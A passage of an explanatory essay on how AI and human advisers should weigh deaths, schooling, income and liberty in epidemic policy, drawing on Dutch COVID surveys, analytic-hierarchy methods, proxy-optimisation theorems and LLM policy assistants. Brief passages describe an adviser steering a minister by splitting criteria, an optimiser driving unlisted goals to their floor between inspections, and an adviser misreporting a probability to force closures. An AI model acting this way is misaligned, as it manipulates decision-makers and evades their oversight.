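People make a similar mistake when they state their weights. In an experiment published in 1993, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber varied the gap between the best and worst levels of a criterion and found that people adjusted their ratings of its importance too little. Swing questions should help because they include the gap, but a minister who feels strongly about saving lives may still give deaths a rating of 100 without looking at how large the gap is.

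Weights also depend on how finely the adviser divides the criteria. Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found in 1988 that people give a criterion more total weight when it is split into several smaller ones. Suppose the adviser lists primary and secondary schooling separately, and the minister rates each swing at 20 instead of rating schooling as a whole at 25. The total weight on schooling rises from 0.15 to 0.22. B still wins here, but if the options were closer, splitting the criterion could change the result.

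An adviser that wants to be thorough about outside objectives will tend to list them in detail, which may give them more influence than the decider intended. It could also do this on purpose, steering a minister away from closing schools by listing six harms to pupils separately, all of which could be true. One safeguard is to ask the minister how much weight to give schooling as a whole, ask again with the parts listed, and show the minister any difference.

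### What the Dutch would accept to prevent a death

Weights can also come from people's choices. In *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19*, Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter (2020) thought that few people could reliably say how many cases of lasting mental illness they would tolerate to prevent one death, so they asked people to choose between whole policies instead. Their survey began on 22 April 2020, the morning after the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, spoke on television about the dilemmas of easing the lockdown.

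Each of 1,009 adults chose nine times between two strategies for leaving lockdown. The survey described the strategies only by their effects, not by measures such as reopening schools. The seven effects included deaths, lasting injuries, children left with a lasting educational disadvantage, households with a large and lasting loss of income, and a one-off tax. The researchers gave each strategy a total, V, equal to the weighted sum of its effects, as in MCDA. They assumed that a person chooses strategy 1 over strategy 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^(V₂ − V₁)), then estimated the weights that best fitted people's choices.

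To prevent one death, people would on average accept either a lasting educational disadvantage for 18 children or 77 households losing more than 15% of their income for more than three years. The weight on the tax implied about €2.3m per death, close to the €2.6m that the Dutch roads authority uses.

People differed widely around these averages. When the researchers allowed for three groups with different weights, the largest group, about half of the sample, cared mainly about deaths and the pressure on hospitals. This group's weights imply that one death is as bad as a lasting disadvantage for about 61 children. For a second group, 29% of the sample, the figure is about 12. In the remaining 20%, the number of deaths had no statistically clear effect on people's choices, but taxes had a strong effect. Older people were more likely than the young to be in this last group, although the virus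 was much more dangerous to them.

The figure of 18 children also depends on the choice of statistical model. The model with three groups fitted the choices better, and it gives an average of about 37 children across people of different ages, sexes and levels of education. This doubles the estimated weight on a death, relative to schooling, from the same survey answers. An adviser who told a minister that "the Dutch public" accepts 18 would be giving a figure that reflects the choice of model as well as the views of the Dutch.

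Some people may not use weights in this way. Chorus and colleagues tested whether people disliked a strategy that combined more deaths with lower taxes more than their separate dislikes of deaths and taxes would explain. About three-quarters of the sample did in one version of the model, but only about a tenth did in versions designed to separate the effects more cleanly. If this aversion is real, a weighted sum will misjudge these people's views because it omits their extra dislike of the combination.

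A second Dutch exercise was closer to the decision ministers faced. Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021), in *Public participation in crisis policymaking*, offered people eight ways to relax the lockdown between 20 May and 20 July 2020, such as reopening restaurants or letting care homes admit visitors. Participants saw estimates of each option's effects and could recommend as many options as they liked, as long as the pressure on health care rose by no more than 50%. The website included a warning that an increase above 25% would overstretch hospitals. The participants were 26,293 volunteers and a panel of 3,358 people chosen to match the population by age and sex. The researchers showed different participants different estimates for the same option, which let them infer how much each effect mattered.

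Participants wanted some relaxation, but not enough to overload the hospitals badly. Many supported reopening hairdressers and other trades that involve close contact. They treated 100 deaths among people under 70 as equivalent to 168 deaths among people over 70. Chorus and colleagues could not have found this weighting, because they had dropped a similar age distinction from their survey after officials called it irrelevant to the decision. The later team included the distinction because academics found it interesting. The people who choose the criteria therefore decide which weights a survey can measure.

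Participants' written comments made the same problem clearer. People disliked options that freed only some groups, such as people with immunity or residents of the northern provinces. They wanted measures that would lead to "unity" and not "division". The researchers had not estimated effects on unity, so no weights on the effects they did estimate could have captured this concern. An adviser who asks only for weights on a fixed list will miss such objections, and should at least ask what is missing from the list.

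The worked example has no column for liberty. Liberty is easier to include in a choice experiment than in a table, because people can compare descriptions without a unit. *Trade-offs during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a Portuguese experiment with 2,191 responses. It found that people would accept six months of strict lockdown instead of mild restrictions if this prevented about 24 deaths a day. The country in the worked example has roughly the same population as Portugal, and A prevents about 36 more deaths a day there than B. On the Portuguese weights, the loss of liberty alone would not rule out A, though the lost schooling and output still might.

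All these choices were hypothetical, and the Dutch ones came from a few weeks in one spring. Chorus and colleagues expected the weights to change as the threat changed. Still, Mouter's team began designing its exercise on 9 April and had all the answers by 4 May, so a government could repeat it during an epidemic.

### Whose weights, and from when

The fourth view is simplest when the person who decides also lives with the result, but a minister decides for millions of others. Suppose the minister cares about deaths and output but not schooling, and keeps the weights on deaths and output in the same ratio. A now scores 70.6 and B 69.8, so the adviser recommends A, strict closure with schools shut for all eight weeks. The adviser has applied the minister's weights correctly, but pupils, who can't vote, lose 30 more days of school than under B.

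One answer is that elections exist to deal with this. The minister is accountable, and an adviser who replaces the minister's weights with better ones has taken over the decision. The Government Analysis Function proposes a smaller correction, in which the facilitator of an MCDA workshop challenges views that seem to come from personal ambition by asking how they relate to government policy and the national interest. This helps when a minister is selfish, but not when a government sincerely undervalues schooling.

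Mouter and colleagues give several reasons to ask the public. Citizens may know things that officials overlook, for instance that people on low incomes may break quarantine because they need to earn. The choices of 2020 also went beyond anything governments had put to voters at the previous election, and people may be more willing to follow rules they helped to choose. But participants in these exercises usually form their views alone, and some scholars think people need discussion to reach a considered view. Dutch people also disagree about how much say they want, according to *Preferences for public engagement in decision-making regarding four COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions*, a survey about measures such as the curfew.

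Using the public's average would not fully protect the pupils either. Both Dutch exercises surveyed only adults. In an average, the majority's preferences can also outweigh those of the people who bear most of a loss, and guessing what those people want is risky, as the older participants' answers suggest. An adviser can run the calculation with both the minister's weights and the public's instead of choosing between them. If both favour B, the disagreement doesn't matter for this decision. If they don't, the minister should know that before announcing a policy, but may still have good reasons to go ahead.

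A decider's weights can also change over time. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers AI advisers built around the values of one user. Lang prefers them to advisers with a fixed creed, partly because people seldom accept any moral theory whole and because the right choice can depend on a person's history. But when the user's values change, such an adviser must either keep to the original values or follow the new ones, a choice Lang calls the *Anchoring Problem*. The change may be a considered revision or a lapse the person will regret.

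Ministers have this problem in an epidemic. The weights a government agrees on in a planning exercise may look callous when hospitals are filling up, and the weights it adopts then may look reckless a year later, when pupils sit their exams. Lang proposes that the adviser reason with the user and point out where the user's stated values, hoped-for values and past behaviour disagree. Suppose a minister now values preventing a death at £2.1m, but last month's decision made sense only at a value above £4m. The adviser can say so and ask which value the minister wants to keep, but it should not average the two without telling the minister.

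### Models that ask for weights and models that invent them

An AI assistant could take a minister through the swing questions in a few minutes. For all but the simplest problems, the British guide for officials recommends a workshop of at least half a day with a trained facilitator, and few ministers can spare that in an emergency. The assistant would save time on arithmetic and explanation, but much of a workshop is argument among people who disagree, and asking one minister three questions can't replace that.

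Some research systems do begin with a person's priorities. Boresta and colleagues describe one called LISTEN, in which a user writes down what matters and a language model turns the description into numerical weights, then revises them. The model chooses the numbers, and "Schooling matters a great deal to me" could mean a weight of 0.15 or 0.40, so the user needs to see the figure and be able to correct it.

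Other systems tell a language model to play a patient, a doctor or an expert, and use the weights it produces instead of asking a person. Boresta and colleagues tested how reliable such weights are. They gave three copies of a small model roles on an outpatient clinic's staff, with one responsible for patients' access, one for the doctor's workload and one for the schedule. Each copy rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime on a scale from 1 to 9.

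At first, as intended, each copy gave more relative weight to its own concern than the others did in all 12 comparisons, which covered three roles under four sets of conditions. The copies then exchanged ratings and revised them over three rounds. Only three of the 12 differences clearly remained, and six had reversed. When the copies also exchanged arguments, one difference remained and three reversed. The copies also became less responsive to the facts. Increasing the projected overtime raised the average rating for overtime by 2.5 points before the exchange, but by only 1.0 to 1.3 points after it.

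Averaging the ratings a little in each round preserved all 12 differences. This was expected because the averaging rule moves the ratings closer together without changing their order, but it does show that the discussion lost differences that averaging would have kept. A minister who commissioned a debate between a simulated parent and a simulated doctor might receive a compromise that reflected neither role.

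In a second experiment, Boresta and colleagues inferred weights from choices, as the Dutch researchers had. Two larger models chose between ways of running an emergency department, one with shorter waits and the other with fewer opening hours for its minor injuries unit. The smaller of the two models chose whichever option came first in 85% to 90% of the test comparisons. Always predicting the first option was as accurate as using a rule based on waiting times and opening hours. In six of 30 trials, this model chose an option that was worse on both counts, always when the better option came second. The larger model never did that, but it still chose the first option in 69% to 82% of the ordinary comparisons, where a consistent chooser would do so half the time.

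These were small models, and in the second experiment the researchers had switched off their step-by-step reasoning. The larger one did better, and today's leading systems may do better still. In the first experiment, the researchers also asked how important each criterion was in general, without stating its best and worst levels. The Government Analysis Function calls this kind of weighting invalid, so even stable ratings would have been a poor basis for a schedule. Stability would also not make the ratings anyone's preferences, and Boresta and colleagues do not claim that the weights match those of real patients or staff.

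Several teams have tried to make model-generated weights more orderly with the *analytic hierarchy process*, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. A person compares the criteria two at a time, using 1 for equal importance, 3 for slightly more, 5 for clearly more and up to 9 for extremely more. Suppose a minister rates deaths at 3 against output and 4 against schooling, and output at 2 against schooling. The method combines these answers into weights of about 0.62 for deaths, 0.24 for output and 0.14 for schooling. It also checks whether the answers are consistent. If deaths count three times as much as output, and output twice as much as schooling, deaths should count six times as much as schooling, not four. The mismatch gives a consistency ratio of about 0.02, well below the usual limit of 0.1. If the minister had instead rated schooling at 2 against deaths, the ratio would be about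 0.6, and the adviser would have to ask again.

Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, had models carry out the whole process on legal questions, such as whether a judge may ethically take some action, producing the criteria, the weights and the answer. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, improved from 73% correct to 78% when told to use the method, and to 82% when a team of automatically created agents shared the work. But Llama 3 fell from 68% to 53% with the same instructions. People also found the process hard. The researchers discarded 12 of the 20 sets of judgements from groups of law students because the criteria were invalid or the comparisons inconsistent.

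Legal questions of this kind have accepted answers, so Han and colleagues could check whether a model's weights led to the right one. There is no accepted answer to how much a day of school counts against a death. If a model reaches B using its own weights, the only way to test them is to ask the minister whether they match the minister's own.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Doc2AHP*, go further in leaving out the person who decides. Their system sorts the paragraphs of a set of documents into groups, turns each group into a criterion, and has several model agents compare the criteria. If the comparisons are inconsistent, the system adjusts them until they are consistent. A "leader" agent can impose priorities (the paper's example is "Safety should be significantly more important than Cost"). The team tested the system on reviews of films, hotels and beer, where a stranger's priorities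 do little harm. In an epidemic, a language model acting as the leader agent would make the main political decision by setting those priorities.

The adjustment also removes conflicts between a minister's comparisons, which are a useful warning. A conflict may mean that the minister hasn't yet decided how much schooling matters, and the adviser can ask. Once a system has adjusted the numbers, its weights look more coherent than most people's, and a reader looking at them can't tell whether they reflect anyone's actual priorities.

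Some users will not want to answer questions about weights. The school head with an hour to decide about a flu outbreak may prefer a quick suggestion. The assistant can reasonably guess the head's weights, if it states the guess clearly enough for the head to reject it. It might suggest staying open, and say it has assumed the head would accept a few more mild cases to keep lessons going, but not a serious risk to a pupil with asthma.

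## What happens to goals missing from an optimiser's objective

An adviser that follows the first view leaves schooling, income and liberty to others. Whether this is safe depends partly on how its proposals affect those goals. If the side effects are sometimes good and sometimes bad, other advisers can deal with them case by case. But if pursuing the domain objective tends to harm the other goals, a more capable adviser will do more damage.

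In the worked example, option A has the fewest deaths and closes schools for all eight weeks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, this kind of result is no coincidence.

### Why the unlisted goals fall

In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a machine changes the world on the person's behalf. The person can't describe everything that matters, so the machine's objective lists only some of the attributes. The main assumptions are:

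- The person is better off whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.
- All the attributes draw on the same limited resources. Raising any of them uses some up, and lowering any of them frees some.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The machine's score rises with each listed attribute and doesn't depend on the others.
- The machine keeps changing the world until its score is as high as the resources allow.

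Suppose the machine's objective includes health but not schooling, and the machine settles on a state where schooling is above its minimum. It could score higher by cutting schooling slightly and spending the freed resources on health, so this can't be its best state. Therefore, if the machine settles on any state, every attribute missing from its objective must be at its minimum.

This doesn't yet prove harm, because the extra health might be worth more than the lost schooling. A second theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee harm. Let U(s) be the total value of state s to the person, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that the resources allow s. The first condition is that, for every number u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or makes the person worse off. This tends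 to happen when each further gain in an attribute does less good per unit of resources. The second condition is that an unlisted attribute has a low enough floor. If both conditions hold, the person ends up worse off than at the start, whichever attributes the objective lists and whatever route the machine takes.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of this model, gives an example with two goals, happiness and beauty. The example works equally well with health and schooling. Total value is health plus schooling, and neither can fall below 0. A state is possible only if 2^health + 2^schooling is at most 20, so each extra unit of either goal uses up twice as much of this limit as the one before. The best possible total is 6.64, with both goals at 3.32. Suppose a country starts with 3 units of each and tells a machine to maximise health.

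| Stage | Health | Schooling | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| The machine has used the spare resources | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| It has cut schooling to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| It has cut schooling to the floor | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the optimiser does some good, and anyone who checked on it then would be pleased. By the end, it gives up two units of schooling for a quarter of a unit of health. If schooling could fall to −10, the total would end at about −5.7.

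### Two remedies and their limits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to limit the machine's impact. If the machine must leave every unlisted attribute unchanged, and its objective scores the listed ones as the person values them, then any rise in its score makes the person better off. In the example, schooling would stay at 3 and the total would reach 6.58, close to the best possible. The remedy is difficult to apply because the machine must protect attributes that nobody listed, including ones nobody thought of.

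The second remedy is to update the objective. The person inspects the world at regular intervals and can change the objective or switch the machine off. Inspection alone isn't enough, because the machine might wreck an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain before the first check. In that worst case, the person's best option is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the machine wastes nothing, so it cuts unlisted attributes only to raise listed ones.

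The person should then list the attributes on which extra resources would do the most good. This guarantees improvement as long as the machine makes only small changes between inspections. In the second row of the table, resources already do one and a half times as much good in schooling as in health, so the person should change the objective at that point. Combining the remedies works better still, because the world moves towards the best possible state if the objective always lists the attributes on which resources do the most and the least good and the machine holds everything else constant.

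Neth objects that this requires the person to know how much benefit resources would bring in every attribute. Someone who could measure that would hardly need an incomplete objective. Neth suggests the less demanding rule of stopping when things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better objective. This can still fail when harm appears late. A government might not discover how much pupils have missed until they sit their exams, and might then struggle to separate the effects of school closures from those of the epidemic.

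### When the theorem applies to an adviser

Neth points out that the theorem predicts harm only if the floor is low enough. If the country in the example had started with 2 units of each goal, maximising health would have raised the total from 4 to 4.25. The theorem also doesn't apply to anyone for whom there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes testing instead whether every possible state with an unlisted goal at its floor is worse than the present. If so, and the goal is above its floor today, a machine that pursues its objective to the end will leave the person worse off. A country that closed its schools permanently would probably meet this condition, however healthy its people became, but an eight-week closure might not. In the worked example, A takes schooling to its floor for eight weeks, yet someone who values preventing a death at more than £4.25m should still prefer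 it to B.

The assumption about shared resources can also fail. Closing schools under option C frees no resources for health, so even an adviser who counts only deaths would choose B over C and keep schools open.

The biggest difference between the machine in the model and an adviser is that the machine acts on the world directly and doesn't stop. An adviser who answers one question makes one proposal, which the minister can refuse. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper, but its meta-review (2020) recorded a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. That concern seems justified for a chatbot that suggests closing a school for two weeks.

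It is less reassuring for a system that searches thousands of simulated policies before proposing one. The system may already have pushed its objective to the limit in simulation, so adopting that one proposal can cause all the damage. The power to refuse also helps only if the minister can see the damage. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person sees the whole state of the world at every inspection, including the unlisted attributes. British ministers in 2020 saw much less, since SAGE had no economic counterpart.

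### Moving journeys without reducing them

Researchers have begun to build systems of this kind for epidemics. In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave each of several US states a language model as its policy assistant. They prompted each model to slow the spread of disease, and the models exchanged information before deciding. The team then replayed April to December 2020 in a simulation fitted to real data on cases, deaths and travel.

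Under the main scheme, each model could change when people travelled into its state but not how many came. If 80,000 people were due from another state over eight weeks, the model might admit 5,000 in the first week and 15,000 in the fourth, but the total had to stay at 80,000. Shi and colleagues report 39% fewer infections and 27% fewer deaths across states than actually occurred. In the five-state experiment they describe in most detail, there were 25.7% fewer infections and 34.0% fewer deaths.

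The study measured infections, deaths, active cases and how evenly the states shared the improvement, but not economic or social harm. Fixing the total number of journeys protects travel, an outside objective, without putting a value on each journey. But it doesn't protect the timing of journeys, and someone who arrives a month late for a harvest job or a funeral has lost the reason for going. It also requires an estimate of how many people would have travelled anyway. The simulation took that number from historical records, but a government in April 2020 would have had to guess it.

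Schools and shops were safe for a simpler reason, which is that the models had no power to close them.

A second scheme let each model halve arrivals from one other state for two weeks at a time. The team warned the models in the prompt that the travellers might go elsewhere. In the five-state experiment, deaths in Texas fell by 41%, compared with 33% under the main scheme. Infections fell by more than half in Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas but rose by more than 10% in Arizona and Virginia, because diverted travellers took the virus there. Infections in Arizona are an outside objective for a model advising Texas, so this is a small example of the damage that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predict, although the same scheme reduced total infections when the team tried it on 20 states.

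### A proportionality check that looks only at the disease

EpiWorld, the system Memon and colleagues built around a learned simulation, controls a much wider range of measures. On US data it sets the level of 13, including school and workplace closures and stay-at-home orders. Its objective in the experiments was to reduce hospitalisations. In a test on the Omicron wave of early 2022, its policies cut hospitalisations by 59% over eight simulated weeks, compared with the policies states actually used.

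Fixed rules limit what the system should propose. One rule classifies the phase of the epidemic, using data such as the trend in cases and the pressure on intensive care, and permits stricter measures in more dangerous phases. A proportionality check then compares each proposal with what the phase permits, and requires legal authority for lockdowns and limits on movement. "Proportionality" here means in proportion to the disease, so the check doesn't count lost lessons or wages. Memon and colleagues acknowledge that the system's present goals don't include economic and political constraints. A minister told that a school closure had passed this check might well assume that someone had weighed it against the lost schooling.

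The system also often departed from the rules. Over 2,640 decisions, the rules permitted some kind of closure 37% of the time but never permitted a full stay-at-home order. Only 59% of the system's proposals followed the rules. Most of the others kept masks and testing in place while a wave was receding, which Memon and colleagues consider almost no burden. They call the remaining 2% of proposals unsafe and would refer them to a human for approval.

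Memon and colleagues found a more encouraging result for outside objectives when they compared the language model with a simple rule on simulated COVID-19 data. Both chose from the same measures and were about equally strict on average (roughly 0.50 for the model and 0.485 for the rule, on a scale from 0 to 1). The language model reduced hospitalisations by 36.5% and the rule by only 21.4%, so most of the model's advantage came from choosing better times and places. A system can therefore improve health without imposing more restrictions overall. But average strictness doesn't show whether the restrictions fell on schools or on bars.

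The way researchers score these systems can also work against outside objectives. ADIOS, a rival to EpiWorld, included a penalty for strict measures in its objective. It cut hospitalisations in the Omicron test by 33%, compared with EpiWorld's 59%, but the comparison covered only hospitalisations. If ADIOS allowed some extra hospitalisations in order to keep more places open, its score didn't reflect that benefit. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan likewise describe a group of ten model "mayors" that halved the year's cases as their strongest performer, without counting the harm from the restrictions.

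### Constraints compared with weights

The penalty in ADIOS works as a weight, so a large enough health benefit can justify any restriction. Shi and colleagues' main scheme instead treats the travel total as a fixed constraint, which must hold however large the health benefit of breaking it would be.

Weights are hard to set by trial and error. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a navigation task in which a program must reach a goal while meeting other requirements, such as staying out of lava. The program ignores a requirement if its weight is too low and neglects the goal if the weight is too high. Trying seven values for each weight took 7 training runs with one requirement, 49 with two and 343 with three, and the share of runs that succeeded fell with each added requirement.

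A small reward in the wrong place can also do a lot of harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a program receives a twentieth of the final goal's reward for reaching a stepping stone to that goal. Its best policy is then to stay at the stepping stone.

Minimising a weighted sum of harms can never select some options, whatever the weights. *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025), a position paper, gives the general argument, which the worked example can illustrate. Suppose the government has another option, F, with 3,500 deaths, £7bn of lost output and 25 lost school days. F is exactly halfway between A and B on output and schooling, but has 500 more deaths than the halfway point. Under any weights, F therefore does more total harm than the average of A and B, so at least one of them does less harm than F, and an adviser using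 a weighted sum would never choose it. But if pupils who miss more than 25 days can't finish their courses, that limit rules out A, and F has the fewest deaths of the remaining options. An adviser told to minimise deaths within the limit would therefore choose F.

Whether this counts against weights depends on why the limit exists. If something important changes at 25 days, a constraint expresses that better than a weight. If each lost day does about as much harm as the last, the constraint is crude, because the adviser would use all 25 days to prevent a single death but refuse a 26th that would prevent a thousand. Constraints can also conflict. No option has both fewer than 3,000 deaths and at most 25 lost school days, so a minister who demanded both would have to decide which limit to relax.

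Setting a limit involves a value judgement, just as setting a weight does, and an adviser can help by explaining what would be gained and lost by changing it. If the minister set a limit of 10 lost school days, the adviser would recommend B. It could add that raising the limit to 25 days would prevent another 500 deaths, but output would fall by a further £2bn and each pupil would miss another 15 days of school.

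Neither method protects a goal that nobody has named. Restricting what a system can do gives broader protection, since a model that can only reschedule travel can't close a school, even if its designers never thought about schooling. But the model also can't recommend closing a school when that would be the right decision.

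## Whether advice can be kept free of the adviser's values

The first, third and fourth views all need an adviser who can supply facts without adding values. If the estimates contain the adviser's values, the minister makes only part of the value judgement. Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether anyone can keep facts and values apart.

### How sure an adviser has to be

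Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot accept a hypothesis without making a value judgement. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects.

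For example, suppose hospital admissions are rising, and an adviser must decide whether to tell the government that a new wave of an epidemic has begun. If the adviser does, the government will close schools and restaurants. If there is no wave, the closures waste £3bn. If there is a wave and the adviser stays quiet, the government has to impose the same closures later, and 4,000 more people die.

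Let p be the probability that a wave has begun, F the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from missing a wave. Raising the alarm has an expected loss of (1 − p)F, and staying quiet has an expected loss of pM, so raising the alarm is better when p is greater than F/(F + M). Pauker and Kassirer published an equivalent formula in 1980 for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient.

F is £3bn, but M depends on the value of preventing a death. The official values discussed under the second view give very different thresholds.

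| Value of preventing one death | Cost of missing a wave | Raise the alarm if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| £0.3m | £1.2bn | 71% |
| £0.7m | £2.8bn | 52% |
| £2.26m | £9.0bn | 25% |
| £10m | £40bn | 7% |

Suppose two advisers agree, from the same evidence, that there is a 40% chance a wave of the disease has begun. One values preventing a death at £2.26m and announces that a wave has begun. The other uses £0.7m and tells the minister that it is too early to say. They differ only because they value a life differently, though both statements sound like claims about the disease.

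### Reporting the probability instead

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that seems, from a sample, to contain no active virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs to be much surer of this than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe may give one of them the wrong answer, but both can use a probability.

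In the alarm example, the adviser would report 40% and say nothing about whether a wave "has begun". The minister could compare that figure with the threshold for closing schools, and a hospital manager could compare it with a lower threshold for postponing operations.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 40% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 40%, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he admitted that his position required a satisfactory theory of probability, and that the difficulties might make the position untenable.

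The objection is easier to see in practice, because an adviser has to decide what to count before calculating anything. Some hospital patients test positive after being admitted for something else, such as a broken leg. Suppose the 40% figure includes some of these patients. Leaving them all out would lower it to 30%, and including them all would raise it to 55%. An adviser who worries most about missing a wave has a reason to include them.

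The philosopher Heather Douglas describes a real case of this kind in *Values in Science*. Scientists gave rats dioxin, an environmental contaminant, for two years and then examined slides of their livers. Toxicologists who looked at the same slides disagreed about which changes were cancerous, and repeating the study with a better method would have cost millions of dollars. Someone had to classify the doubtful slides, and Douglas argues that it is reasonable to consider which mistake would do more harm. The choice of statistical model can be equally important, as it was in the first Dutch survey described under the fourth view.

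No minister could use a report that gave a probability for every doubtful slide and every possible model, as Jeffrey might propose in reply, so somebody has to simplify it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that science advisers must make value judgements for this kind of practical reason. The confidence ratings in some of SAGE's minutes are one such simplification. Chris Whitty told Hallett's Inquiry that SAGE should have distinguished high confidence from low from the beginning. Such ratings help ministers, but someone still has to decide how much certainty counts as "high".

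Jeffrey's advice is still worth following. The probability in the example depends partly on how the adviser counts patients, but the announcement depends on both that and how much weight the adviser gives to a death. Reporting the probability removes the judgement about deaths, which is the larger of the two, and the adviser can disclose how they counted patients.

### Which uses of values are legitimate

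Douglas accepts that values affect scientific conclusions and asks which ways of using them are legitimate. A value has what Douglas calls a *direct role* when it is itself a reason for a choice. Douglas has no objection to scientists using values this way when they reject a method because it would make primates suffer, or study a subject because it interests them. When a value only helps to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, it has an *indirect role*. Once scientists are interpreting evidence, Douglas allows social and ethical values only this indirect role, because otherwise people could believe whatever they wished were true.

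An adviser who raises the alarm at a 40% chance of a wave, because missing one would kill thousands, is using a value indirectly. Reporting that chance as 60% to get the schools closed uses a value directly and misleads the minister. Outsiders can't inspect an adviser's reasoning, but Douglas suggests watching how the adviser responds to new evidence. If admissions fall for two weeks, the adviser who raised the alarm at 40% should withdraw it. An adviser who never changes position either cares about only one of the two possible mistakes or is ignoring the evidence, and Douglas thinks either is grounds for not relying on that adviser.

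Philosophers still disagree about whether advice can be kept free of the adviser's values. Elliott (2013), in *Douglas on Values*, argues that the distinction between direct and indirect roles for values is ambiguous. Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht (2023), in *Value-Free Ideal Is an Epistemic Ideal*, defend value-free science as an ideal for the pursuit of knowledge. But according to Dressel (2022), that ideal has lost much of its support, and many specialists now reject it.

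Advice to a minister also raises the question of whose values should set the threshold of evidence. In Rudner's account, the scientist has to judge how bad each mistake would be. If the minister is responsible for the decision, the adviser should use the minister's judgement instead, and so needs to know what it is.

### When modellers guessed what ministers would accept

The scientists who modelled COVID-19 for the British government often did not know its objectives. This is why John Edmunds's group spent too little time on lockdowns in early March 2020. Hallett traces the problem to a lack of stated objectives and "red lines", the measures that ministers would refuse to consider. Without them, advisers were cautious about which measures they modelled. Robert Hoyle, head of science at the Welsh Government's science office, asked at a first meeting what the strategy was. He was told, in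 essence, that it was to reduce harm, and he was never convinced that it became any clearer.

Nothing in Edmunds's evidence suggests that the group's estimates were biased. Values influenced an earlier step, when the modellers chose which measures to study. Reporting probabilities can't correct that choice, because there is no probability to report for a measure that nobody modelled. Douglas's rule doesn't exclude the choice either, since the rule lets values guide what researchers study. The problem was that the modellers were acting on a guess about other people's values, and ministers who didn't know about the guess couldn't correct it. Later that month, ministers ordered the measure that the group had studied too little.

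The effort to keep science and politics apart was partly responsible. Whitty and Patrick Vallance took SAGE's advice to ministers, and Edmunds called them "scrupulous" about not reporting the government's discussions back. Hallett thinks this protected the advice from outside influence. But the separation also left scientists unsure what ministers wanted or how they used the advice. One adviser said it often seemed to vanish into a "black hole". From December 2020 the head of the government's Covid-19 Taskforce attended SAGE and modelling meetings, and the modellers got a better idea of which policies were conceivable.

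Hallett wants governments to explain their strategy and objectives to advisers from the start of any future pandemic. Advisers would then not have to guess, but a stated red line can narrow the options they consider as much as a guessed one. In early March, ministers might well have ruled out a lockdown before seeing an estimate of what it would achieve. Advisers could guard against this by modelling at least one option they expect ministers to reject. If they have no time for that, they could tell ministers which options they left out and why.

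### Thresholds inside language models

A language model that makes a recommendation applies some threshold, whether or not anyone chose it. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four models (two sizes each of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1) the medical records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of diabetes was high or low. Without instructions about how serious each kind of mistake would be, all four tended to answer "high". The largest, a Llama model, flagged 93% of the women who had or developed diabetes, but also 53% of those who did not. A clinic that used this model would have adopted its balance between missed cases and false alarms without choosing it.

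The team then told the models how bad each mistake was. A model should label more women high-risk when a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm than when it is twice as bad, and fewer when a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a missed case rather than twice. Four models and three wordings gave 12 tests, and the answers moved correctly in both directions in only two. The two larger models passed with the original wording but failed when the researchers paraphrased it. In eight of the ten failures, raising the number mostly moved the answers in the same direction, whichever mistake it described.

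These are older models, and they answered without step-by-step reasoning, so current systems may do better. But a minister who tells an assistant how bad each mistake would be should at least check that this affects the recommendation. It may be safer to follow Jeffrey and ask the model for a probability, then do the comparison separately. The researchers could estimate each woman's risk from the models' internal activity about as accurately as with standard statistical methods, but this doesn't show that the models would have stated accurate probabilities if asked.

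### The behavioural feasible set

Instructions may also fail because training has made some recommendations very hard to obtain. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, studies this in business decisions. Before selling access to a general model, developers train it towards aims such as safety and honesty, a process called *alignment*. The *behavioural feasible set* is the range of recommendations the model can still realistically produce afterwards. Customers' instructions can shift its answers within that range but can't widen it.

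Suppose a minister asks a model the same question many times in neutral words, and a share p₀ of the answers recommend keeping schools open. New instructions change the share to p. Park measures the distance between the two as

d(p, p₀) = p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

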